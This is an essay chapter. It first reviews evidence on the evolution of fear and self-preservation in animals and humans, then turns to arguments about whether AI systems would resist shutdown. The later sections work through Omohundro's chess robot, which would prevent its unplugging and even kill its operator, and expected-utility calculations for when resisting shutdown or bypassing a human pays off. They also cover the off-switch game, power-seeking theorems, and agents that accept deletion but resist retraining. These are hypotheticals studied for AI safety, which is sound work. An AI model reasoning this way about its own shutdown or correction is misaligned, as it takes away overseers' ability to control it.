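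### What fear costs a sparrow

If selection maintains fear, then fear should affect how many offspring animals leave, differences in fear should be partly heritable, and fear should decline when it stops being useful. Each of these predictions could have turned out to be false, so the evolutionary explanation is testable, contrary to what some critics claim.

The ecologist Liana Zanette and her colleagues (2011) tested the first on song sparrows on small islands off British Columbia, where predators usually take at least half of the young. The team protected every nest with an electric fence and netting, and filmed the nests continuously to check that no predator got in. Then they played recordings near the nests every few minutes, day and night, four days on and four days off, throughout a 130-day breeding season. Twelve females heard predators such as hawks, owls and raccoons. Another twelve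 heard harmless animals that sound similar, such as a goose instead of a raven.

The females that heard predators produced 40 percent fewer offspring, even though no predator could reach their nests. They laid fewer eggs, a smaller share of the eggs hatched, and more of the nestlings died. These females built their nests in denser, thornier vegetation and left their eggs uncovered for longer, and both parents brought food less often.

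Fear alone can therefore greatly reduce the number of young a bird raises. The experiment measured only the harm fear does, because the fences had removed the danger it normally protects against. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from 24 females in a single season. Denim and Tweed's *Frightened birds make bad parents* adds that this was a short-term response, which prey in the wild might offset by changing their behaviour in other ways.

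Evidence about the heritability of fear in people comes from twins. Identical twins share nearly all of their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in how fearful they are than fraternal twins, genes probably account for some of the variation in fearfulness. Twin studies usually attribute between a quarter and a half of the variation in people's fears to genetic differences. Selection could therefore change how fearful people are, but these studies don't show that it has. Heritability also doesn't explain why nearly everyone can feel fear, because it measures only how much genes contribute to differences between people.

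### Lizards without predators

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk right up to them. He suggested that they had lost a wasteful habit of fleeing because they had few predators. Biologists measure this tameness by *flight initiation distance*, how close a person can get before the animal flees.

Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, compared how close a person could get before a lizard fled, in 66 species from islands and continents around the world. Island species let people come closer than mainland species did, and species on islands farther from the mainland let them come closer still. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the lizards' size and how fast people approached. It may not apply to all animals, since an earlier study found no such difference in kangaroos and wallabies.

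Comparing different species leaves many other differences uncontrolled. Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii* by studying a single species, the Aegean wall lizard. It once lived across a large landmass in what is now the Aegean Sea. After the last ice age, the rising sea cut most of the islands off from one another at times geologists can estimate, and left them with different predators. One researcher, always in the same clothes, walked towards 913 lizards on 37 islands and at one site on the Greek mainland.

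Lizards tended to flee sooner on islands with more types of predator. On Naxos, which has all six types the team counted, they fled when the researcher was on average 2.8 metres away. On Chtenia, a tiny predator-free islet that has been isolated for about 450,000 years, they waited until the researcher was 1 metre away. The fit was far from perfect, since the seven lizards the team tested on another predator-free islet fled at an average of 2.6 metres.

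Lizards on islands without predators might be calm just because nothing has ever chased them, which would require no genetic change. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of research on island animals, notes that studies often suggest a cause for such differences without demonstrating it. The cause is also uncertain in city birds. *Species’ urbanization time but not present urban tolerance predicts avian fear responses* found that bird species that had moved into Prague by 1945 let people come closer than more recent arrivals did. The earlier arrivals may have evolved to be less fearful, or the boldest species may have moved in first.

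Brock and colleagues found some evidence that learning does not fully explain when their lizards run. On 17 islets that had split directly from larger, predator-rich islands, lizards ran later the longer their islet had been separate, even after accounting for the predators living there now. A lizard can learn only from the predators around it today, so an additional effect of time suggests inherited change. But this result depends heavily on two extreme cases, Chtenia and an islet that had been separate for only four years.

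### Foxes bred for tameness

Breeding experiments provide clearer evidence, because the experimenters decide which animals become parents. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. He presented the work as an attempt to improve the fur business (Science News, *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*). He reasoned that, because behaviour depends on biology, breeding for tameness should also change the hormones and brain chemistry behind it (his colleague Lyudmila Trut, *Early Canid Domestication*, 1999).

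The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In each generation, only about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females became parents. At first the chosen foxes were only a little calmer than the rest. By the sixth generation, a few whined for human company and wagged their tails when people approached. Trut called these foxes the "elite." They made up 2 percent of the tame line then and about 70 percent decades later, as she reports in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

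Belyaev and Trut transplanted fetuses between tame and aggressive female foxes to test whether pups learned tameness from their mothers. The pups generally behaved like their genetic mothers. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a later comparison that also points to genes. Foxes whose ancestors had undergone more than 30 generations of selection ate more willingly near people than ordinary farm foxes did. They also had less cortisol in their blood, both before and after people caught and held them. Crosses between the two lines fell in between. Selection had evidently changed the foxes' physical response to a threat as well as their behavior.

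The founders of the tame fox line came from Canadian farm stock, which, according to *Being a Dog*, breeders had already been selecting for docility for more than 50 generations. Tameness therefore took longer to develop than the usual account suggests, in which wild foxes became pets within a few years. *Fear and Foxes* adds that there are problems with the evidence that domesticated animals share a standard set of physical changes, such as floppy ears. Neither point undermines the result about fear, because the ordinary farm foxes used for comparison also had a history on farms. But the foxes were selected for tameness towards people, so they may still fear other animals, such as eagles.

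The foxes show that selection can quickly change inherited fear, although people chose which foxes bred. Fear also declined in the lizards, where nobody intervened, but learning may account for part of that decline. Together these cases are good evidence that the amount of fear in a population depends on whether fear helps its members reproduce. That supports premise 1, but it also weakens any argument that relies on how long evolution took. A few dozen generations of breeding removed most of the foxes' fear of people, even though the defences they inherited are hundreds of millions of years old.

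## Whether animals and humans have a drive to survive

Selection can make an animal more or less fearful without giving it any wish to go on living, and it often favours traits that shorten an animal's life.

### Why salmon die after spawning

A gene becomes more common when its carriers reproduce more than animals without it. Surviving usually helps, because an animal has to be alive to breed. But a gene that doubled an animal's lifespan and also made it sterile would normally disappear with its first carriers. Survival matters in evolution only so far as it promotes reproduction, as the psychologist David Buss argued in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997). His example is the peacock's plumage, which uses up energy and attracts predators but also attracts mates.

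Sockeye, a Pacific salmon, swim from the ocean to the upper reaches of a river, spawn once and die. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, the salmon's death is genetically programmed and not simply a result of exhaustion. Rising cortisol helps cause it. Salmon that breed only once use more than 70 percent of their energy reserves on reproduction, while relatives that can breed again use less than 60 percent.

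The fish probably die after spawning because the journey is so dangerous that one that saved its strength would rarely live to make it twice. Suppose a female can lay 4,000 eggs by using up all her reserves, or 3,000 by keeping enough to survive. If she has a 5 percent chance of returning once to lay another 3,000, holding back gives her 3,150 eggs on average. Spawning once and dying produces more eggs unless her chance of returning is above one in three.

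A comparison of 363 populations of salmon and their relatives supports this explanation. Females evolved to breed once where the risk of death was high, or where producing large eggs greatly reduced their chances of surviving. Some male chinook salmon that never migrate recover from spawning and spawn a second or third time.

### The spider that helps its mate to eat it

The male redback spider, a small Australian relative of the black widow, courts a female for about five hours and then inserts one of his two sperm-carrying organs (Boisseau, Wilder and Barry, 2016, *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance*). A few seconds later he somersaults, landing with his abdomen above her fangs. In about 65 percent of matings, she starts to eat him while he is still transferring sperm.

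The biologist Maydianne Andrade tested whether male redback spiders gain anything from being eaten by their mates. She presented females with two males in succession and worked out which had fathered the young, according to a textbook passage in Zuihitsu's *Redback Spiders and the Meaning of Life*. Males that were eaten had copulated for longer and fertilised more eggs than the survivors, Andrade reported in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (1996). Females that had eaten their first mate were also more likely to reject the next one. The overall advantage in paternity is about twofold, according to her laboratory's page at the University of Toronto Scarborough.

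Whether that is worth dying for depends on how many later matings the male gives up. *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders* (Andrade, 2003) found in field studies that more than 80 percent of males died without finding a mate. Even if females never ate their mates, a male could expect fewer than one mating opportunity in his life. If a mating he survives counts as 1 and a mating that kills him counts as 2, a survivor gets 1 now and, on average, less than 1 later. His total is below 2, so he does worse than the male who dies.

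Researchers are less sure how being eaten helps the male. Fatal copulations last about 25 minutes and the others about 11, but *Pattern of sperm transfer in redback spiders* (2004) found that males deliver most of their sperm in the first 5 minutes. The extra time must help in some other way, perhaps by influencing which sperm the female uses. Boisseau and colleagues also found no sign that females lost interest in other males after eating their mates, although they had only 16 such females. These females' young did survive better and grow faster, which would also benefit the father.

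A male redback that dies after his first insertion can lose half of his paternity to a rival, because the female has two sperm stores and one insertion fills only one of them. Males that survive their wounds usually withdraw and start courting the same female again. Males also skip the somersault when they mate with a female that has not yet reached her final moult, according to *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders*. Neither a general drive to stay alive nor a drive to die describes this behaviour well.

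### Hamilton's rule

A honeybee worker that dies stinging a mammal can still help pass on her genes. Workers rarely lay eggs, so their genes reach later generations mainly through their mother, the queen, and a worker that defends the hive can protect the queen's future offspring.

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. A gene for such help tends to spread when

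rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper loses, and B is the number the relatives gain. The *relatedness* r is roughly the chance that a relative has inherited a copy of the same gene from a recent common ancestor. For full siblings it is 1/2.

Suppose a woman's three siblings will drown unless she saves them, and she can save them only by drowning herself. Each of the four would have two children if they survived. Her death loses two children, so C = 2, and the rescue adds six, so B = 6. Since rB = ½ × 6 = 3, which is more than C, a gene that made such rescues more likely would tend to spread. If she had only two siblings to save, rB would equal C. Saving three half-siblings would not be enough, because r would be 1/4 and rB only 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if three full siblings each had an even chance of reaching the shore on their own, because her help would then add only three children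 on average.

For a worker bee, C is close to zero because she would have had few offspring, if any, had she lived. The rule can therefore favour stinging even though many of the bees in her hive are only her half-sisters.

### Why a rabbit runs

Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, and an animal's motives can be about something else. A bee presumably doesn't multiply relatedness (r) by benefit (B). If the drowning woman had a gene for rescuing her brothers and sisters, it would probably work by making her love them.

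Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring, but people who use contraception want sex without offspring, and other animals presumably don't know that one leads to the other. Human Progress argues more generally that evolution gives creatures more immediate goals, such as food, safety and status, which tended to lead to reproduction in the environments where they evolved. It then names staying alive as the central goal. That doesn't follow, because survival, like reproduction, can result from an animal's goals without being one of them.

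A rabbit eats because it is hungry, pulls its foot away from a thorn because it hurts, and bolts when it sees a fox. These responses keep it alive quite well, but none of them requires the rabbit to have the goal of staying alive or any idea that it could die.

One could use "survival drive" as a name for all these responses taken together. This does little harm when the dangers are familiar, but it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar ones. An animal with a general drive to survive would try to avoid anything it recognised as deadly, while one with only separate responses would be defenceless against any danger that none of them covered.

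People have such gaps too. The carbon dioxide that made S.M. panic builds up whenever someone cannot breathe out properly, but a lack of oxygen by itself causes much less alarm. Pilots at high altitude can become confused or cheerful shortly before they pass out, so air forces train them to recognise the symptoms. The training works because pilots, unlike rabbits, can learn that a pleasant feeling can be a sign of mortal danger.

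### What people add to their fears

Humans are the best candidates for a real survival drive because they know what death is. Someone can give up smoking to avoid a cancer that might develop in thirty years, even though she has no circuit for detecting cancer. She may want to live to see her grandchildren, which would make survival an instrumental goal, or she may want to live for its own sake.

Buss denies that self-preservation is the "master motive" of humans or any other organism. He points out that people tend to fear particular things, such as snakes, heights, darkness and strangers. They also fear exclusion from their group, which threatens both their safety and their chances of finding a mate. On this view, humans have a set of separate fears, along with an understanding of death that lets them see that many of the things they fear could kill them.

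Buss was criticising *terror management theory*, which gives the fear of death a much larger role. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed it in 1986, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. The theory starts from the premise that humans are animals disposed to stay alive but clever enough to realise that they will die. This knowledge could terrify them at any moment. They control the terror by believing in an afterlife or in a culture that will outlast them, and by feeling that they are valuable members of that culture. If the theory is right, the fear of death motivates much religion, patriotism and ambition.

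Buss asked why knowing about death should produce terror rather than careful planning or a burst of promiscuity. In *On the compatibility of terror management theory and perspectives on human evolution*, Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007) replied to later critics that the theory fits modern biology. They describe humans as predisposed "in many ways" toward continued life. This claim is easier to defend than a single master motive, but Buss could accept it too.

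The theory's supporters relied mainly on experiments. In a typical one, some volunteers write about how they feel about their own death and what will happen to their bodies, while others write about something like dental pain. After a short distraction, they all rate two essays, one for and one against their country. The theory predicts that the volunteers who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. Landau and colleagues counted over 300 experiments supporting the theory. In one of them, volunteers who had been thinking about death took longer than others to use a crucifix as a hammer.

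In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 version of the essay experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure based on detailed advice from several of the original authors, and the rest designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The pooled difference was 0.07 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2010 review of earlier studies had estimated it at about 0.8. The laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and one of the original authors had warned against running a study about patriotism at that time.

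Timing explains the other failures less convincingly. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* tested 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, and Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, reported another series of failed replications. Publication bias probably explains part of the earlier positive results. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. They found a moderate effect of 0.34, which corrections for bias reduced to between −0.36 and 0.15.

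One part of the theory has held up. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had 3,447 people in 11 countries write about death or dental pain and then complete word puzzles such as "COFF_ _". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, such as "coffin". So the writing task does put death in people's minds, but this doesn't show that it makes them more patriotic.

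Some psychologists doubt that the effect, where it does occur, has much to do with death. *What's Death Got to Do With It* (Hart, 2019) reviews experiments in which feelings of uncertainty also made people defend their beliefs. The debate continues, and in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Inzlicht (2025) introduced a colleague's reply a week after declaring the social psychology of death finished.

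Many people fear death, but these failures have removed the support for the idea that this fear unconsciously drives much of the rest of human life. That idea was the best-known psychological argument for treating survival as a master motive.

### Suicide and self-sacrifice

People sometimes end their own lives, and parents run into burning houses to save their children, so humans can't have a survival drive that always overrides other motives. They could still have a weaker one. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be terrified as he does it, just as someone on a hunger strike can still be hungry.

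Hamilton's rule can help to explain why a parent would die for a child, but it does not easily explain why a soldier would die for his comrades, who are usually unrelated to him. His loyalty may have evolved among relatives and now extend to his unit, or his training and culture may have produced it. In either case, he understands exactly what will happen to him but cares about something else more than his own survival.

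Most people would say they want to go on living, and there is no reason to doubt them. But this wish seems to depend on much besides fear, including other people, unfinished plans and whether life is bearable. This fits Buss's account better than it fits the idea of a single instinct inherited from the first animals, though no experiment has clearly distinguished between the two.

### What premise 1 can still claim

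According to Premise 1, natural selection gave people "self-preservation". This is well supported if the term means a collection of fears, appetites and reflexes that usually keep people alive. If it means one general survival drive, people may not have one for natural selection to explain.

Zador and LeCun wrote that selection had wired survival into even the simplest nervous systems, but it wired in something more like a rabbit's hunger and tendency to flee. Saying that AI lacks "the survival drive" therefore compares it with something that may not exist in that form even in animals, and is less reassuring than it sounds. A rabbit is hard to catch even though it has no goal of staying alive. An AI system could likewise be hard to switch off because of several narrow tendencies, such as finishing whatever it has started or working around obstacles, none of which is about its own survival.

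The same evidence counts against Harari's claim that survival is the most fundamental goal of any agent. Evolution produced male redback spiders, which give up their lives for a better chance of fathering offspring, and salmon, which are programmed to die after spawning.

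## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

Premise 2 of the argument from evolution is that intelligence alone does not produce fear or self-preservation. Some of the people most worried about AI agree. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Such a system could be extremely intelligent and place no value on its own survival. Bostrom calls the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal the *orthogonality thesis*.

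But the sand counter cannot finish its count if someone switches it off. If it is intelligent enough to realise this, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal and it isn't afraid of anything. So Premise 2 could be true of intelligence on its own and still offer little comfort, because developers build AI systems to pursue goals.

### The chess robot that resists shutdown

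The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* with the example of a chess-playing robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains the reasoning in more detail. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It cannot win any while unplugged, so it rates being unplugged very low and acts to prevent it. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its goal counts against murder.

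Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He expects the chess-playing robot to have other drives too. It would try to get money and computing power, and it would resist attempts to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, but most file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans. He instead uses the term *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Russell put the idea as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," which inspired the example of the coffee robot.

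Omohundro assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains why he expects advanced systems to become more like this. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that could inspect and modify itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. Omohundro may overestimate how thoroughly a system would do this. But the argument about the plug doesn't require perfect rationality, because even a fairly irrational agent can work out that it won't finish a job if someone switches it off.

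### When preventing a shutdown is worth the cost

Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can prevent this, but doing so lowers its score by c, which accounts for time, effort and anything else the agent would rather avoid. It scores 0.7 on average if it does nothing and 1 − c if it prevents the shutdown, so prevention is better whenever c < 0.3.

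This is Nesse's rule for when an animal should flee, C < pL, with the value of the task in place of the animal's life. Selection favoured animals that behaved roughly as though they had done this calculation. Fear helps them behave this way, but an agent that can do the calculation itself doesn't need it.

To resist being shut down, a machine needs to know about the shutdown and have some way of preventing it. An ordinary chess program has neither, because it considers only the board and the legal moves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that more computing power would not change this, because the program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves that it searches. That is right about chess programs, so Omohundro's robot must be a different kind of machine, with a model of the world that includes its own plug. Language models acting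 as agents are more like his robot. They can read an email about their own replacement and may have access to commands that would interfere with it.

### Goals that apply only while the agent is running

The calculation changes if the goal covers only the time the agent is left running. Suppose the agent scores 1 for working properly until someone switches it off, whether or not it has finished. Doing nothing about the shutdown then yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, while preventing it yields 1 − c, which is lower whenever c is greater than zero.

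Human Progress recommends giving AI systems goals of this kind, which apply "only while you are running" and are subject to further instructions. It also suggests a clause that sets the agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. In the example, the clause would be enough to deter resistance even with the original goal, because the agent gets 0.7 on average by doing nothing and would get zero by resisting. But an agent that is certain to be switched off before it has earned anything would get zero whether it complied or was penalized for resisting, so it might resist if it saw any chance of escaping the penalty.

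Giving an agent full marks for an interrupted job can also make shutdown too attractive. If the agent has only a 0.9 chance of finishing the task when left alone, it can expect a higher score by getting someone to switch it off at once. A designer could fix this by giving it exactly 0.9 of full marks for an interrupted job, which would leave it indifferent to shutdown. Soares and colleagues studied such schemes in 2015, and indifference was the best they could achieve.

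Even so, the objection refutes the claim that every goal gives an agent a reason to survive. It is less reassuring about language models, which get whatever goals they have from training. A developer can tell a model to accept shutdown, but that doesn't guarantee that training has produced a goal with that limit.

Indifference also makes an agent less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where they could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The training rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for showing no preference between a short game and a long one. They learned to do both well. Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that in a game that lasts either two moves or five, such an agent will often choose the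 short one and miss coins it could have reached in the long one, no matter how much those coins are worth.

People who worry that AI will resist shutdown would count an agent as a success if it gave up a fortune rather than delay being shut down. But a goal that concerns only how long the agent runs doesn't distinguish between its owner switching it off and a truck destroying it. A useful coffee robot should avoid the truck and still let its owner switch it off.

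### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposes a way to make that distinction. Unlike the chess robot, the robot in this paper aims to do what is best for a particular human, but it is unsure what that is.

The robot has a plan whose value to the human is u. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human about the plan and letting her decide whether to press the switch. The robot doesn't know u, but the human does.

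If she judges correctly, she allows the plan when u is positive and presses the switch when u is negative, so deferring yields the larger of u and 0. Its average value is E[max(u, 0)], where E means the average over the values the robot thinks u might have. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, the robot never does worse on average by deferring than by acting at once or switching itself off. It does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

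Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot does twice as well by deferring, even though it is fairly confident in its plan, because the switch protects it from the outcome it most needs to avoid.

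Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring then yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. If she errs more than a third of the time, this is less than 4, and the robot does better to bypass her.

A robot that is more confident in its plan tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it gives its plan a 0.99 chance of being good, with the same values as before, it should bypass a human who errs more than about 2 percent of the time. A robot that is completely certain its plan is good should bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes people would want a robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

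The robot still has a reason to protect itself from accidents. Lightning is equally likely to strike whether the plan is good or bad, so the robot learns nothing from a strike about whether the plan was worth carrying out, as it could from a human's decision. In the example, a 0.3 chance of lightning would reduce the value of acting from 4 to 2.8. A lightning rod would therefore be worth up to 1.2 to the robot, but it would still leave the switch alone as long as the human was reliable enough.

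Designers cannot get the same benefit just by making a robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful to its owner, and that the loss grows when it has more plans to choose from. They also note that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot that could learn about her wishes in another way might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

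The result depends above all on the robot's goal. The first assumption listed in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Omohundro's chess robot would gain nothing from the human's opinion, because its goal is to win at chess and she can only interrupt it. The game shows that an intelligent agent can have a good reason to accept shutdown, but not how to train one with the right goal and the right amount of doubt.

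### How many goals favour staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom say that almost any goal would lead an agent to protect itself, but neither counted the goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) came close to doing so in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and gets a reward that depends on the state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy gets the most reward.

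In a simple example, an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose one of three other final states. It remains in the state it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the best policy in the other 18 is to stay on. This holds for any four different rewards, because if shutdown is best under one assignment, staying on becomes best when shutdown swaps rewards with another state.

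Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which they call seeking power. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries. The proof requires no assumption about human-like instincts.

But "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers do not choose among them at random. A developer who wanted an obedient system would look for one of the 6 in the example. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and no trained system is optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which is a reason for caution in applying his theorem to them.

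In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis to goals that a system learns in training. They assumed that a system facing a new situation was equally likely to have learned any goal that would have earned full reward during training. Since most such goals favour staying on in the new situation, the system probably avoids shutdown. Thorstad objects that lessons from training carry over to new situations. A model that would not steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either, even if it had never come across one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to accept shutdown in familiar cases would often accept it in new ones. This is a good objection to treating all the goals as equally likely, but it applies only if the training included something relevant to shutdown.

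In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow disputes the claim that an agent will tend to preserve itself as a means to its other goals, even when those goals are chosen at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options were to live or to die, she would be equally likely to prefer either.

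Gallow does find some biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. She is more likely to keep her current desires than to change them in many simple cases, and she tends to make choices that give her more choices later. The second bias resembles the one in the theorem of Turner and colleagues, but it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. All else equal, she will probably play, because far more of her possible plans start with playing. In the example with four final states, staying on happened to be the choice that kept her options open.

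Gallow's conclusion about random desires is less reassuring for the systems people build. A random desire might be for a world in which Sia dies, but customers pay for AI systems that write software or fetch coffee, and a system has to keep running to do either. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it likely to want to do that task. If so, the agent will usually have some reason to keep running until it has finished. But the same training could also make the agent want to do what people tell it, which would give it a reason to stop when asked.

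Gallow also distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws much the same distinction. In the simple calculation, Bostrom's argument shows that an agent stands to lose 0.3 from a shutdown, but not that c is smaller than that.

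Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it helps much in predicting what agents will do. One often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a seat on a committee gives it more power than a sum of money may depend on its goals. This is less of a problem for shutdown, since an agent that is switched off can do nothing, whatever it wants. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power.

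### Agents with more than one goal

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the instrumental argument rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. She said that a person asked for a cup of coffee would not start accumulating all the world's resources or do everything possible to avoid interruption. She added that no one worries that Sora, a program that generates videos, will try to prevent its own shutdown so that it can finish a video.

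Mitchell is right that people don't behave like Omohundro's robot. But someone going out for coffee does look both ways before crossing the road, and would probably object if a stranger tried to lock him in the café. He protects himself and the errand only up to a point, because extreme measures would threaten his other goals, such as staying out of prison and keeping his friends. So her example counts against the prediction that an AI would do *anything* to fetch the coffee, but it is consistent with an AI taking some steps to protect itself and its task. Sora, like a chess program, does not choose among actions that affect whether it stays on.

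Thorstad generalizes the point about other goals, objecting that survival might help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. If an agent wants both to finish its task and to respect people's wishes, for example, resisting shutdown would serve the first goal at the expense of the second. Predicting what the agent would do requires knowing its goals and how much each one matters to it.

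Suppose the agent in the simple calculation also puts a value of 0.5 on doing what people tell it. It would then lose at least 0.5 by resisting shutdown, which is more than the 0.3 it expects to lose by complying, so it complies. But if the task is worth 10 instead of 1, it expects to lose 3 by complying and will resist unless the other downsides of resisting add up to at least 2.5. A moderate respect for people's wishes is therefore enough for small tasks but not for large ones. To be safe in general, the agent would have to give those wishes a weight that no task could exceed.

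The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind interfering after someone had asked it to stop. His example is his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, as it is in the off-switch game.

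Thornley considers it difficult to train such an aversion to interfering. The dispute is partly about how difficult it is and partly about how much is at stake. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments don't show that AI systems would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. But he doesn't expect even sceptics to deny that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers do a lot to prevent it. That weaker claim is enough to be a problem for the argument from evolution, which predicts that AI systems would have no motive to resist shutdown unless someone built it in.

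### How the motive differs from fear

An agent that values self-preservation only as a means to another goal has reason to protect itself only while shutdown would interfere with that goal. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a coffee has no reason to prevent its shutdown after the delivery. Fear in humans and other animals can persist without such a reason. A hiker frightened by a snake is still jumpy after the snake has gone, and a rabbit too old to breed still runs from foxes.

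The motive also weakens if something else can complete the task. Suppose the agent in the simple case has a successor with a 0.9 chance of completing it. The agent now loses only a tenth as much from a shutdown as before, so prevention is worthwhile only if c is below 0.03. If the successor is better at the task, the agent may even have a reason to hand over the task. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which the less capable of two AI systems with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger one can take over.

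Omohundro observes that when many copies of an agent are running, the loss of any one matters less. He still expects each copy to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's. Bostrom thinks that if software can easily duplicate itself, preserving its goal may matter more than preserving any particular copy. Such an agent might accept deletion but resist retraining, which would leave it running with a different goal.

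In one respect, though, instrumental reasoning would protect an agent better than fear protects an animal. Some dangers don't trigger fear. Pilots, for example, can run short of oxygen without feeling alarmed. A reasoning agent could respond to any threat it understood, including a budget cut or a software update, even if it had no ancestors that had survived such a threat.

An agent that preserves itself only as a means to another goal could also be hard to distinguish, from the outside, from one with a survival drive. Bostrom mentions an AI that calculates the digits of pi, which would always have a reason to keep running because it would never finish. One test would be to convince the AI that a successor would continue the calculation just as well. If its motive were only instrumental, it would stop resisting shutdown, but if it had a survival drive, it would keep resisting.

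## Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

Premise 3 of the argument from evolution is that AI systems have not been through the selection that gave animals fear and self-preservation. Engineers make these systems, but that doesn't settle whether the premise is true, because engineers also copy one another and abandon designs that fail. Natural selection doesn't require DNA or even living things, and Darwin thought it applied to languages.

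### Lewontin's conditions

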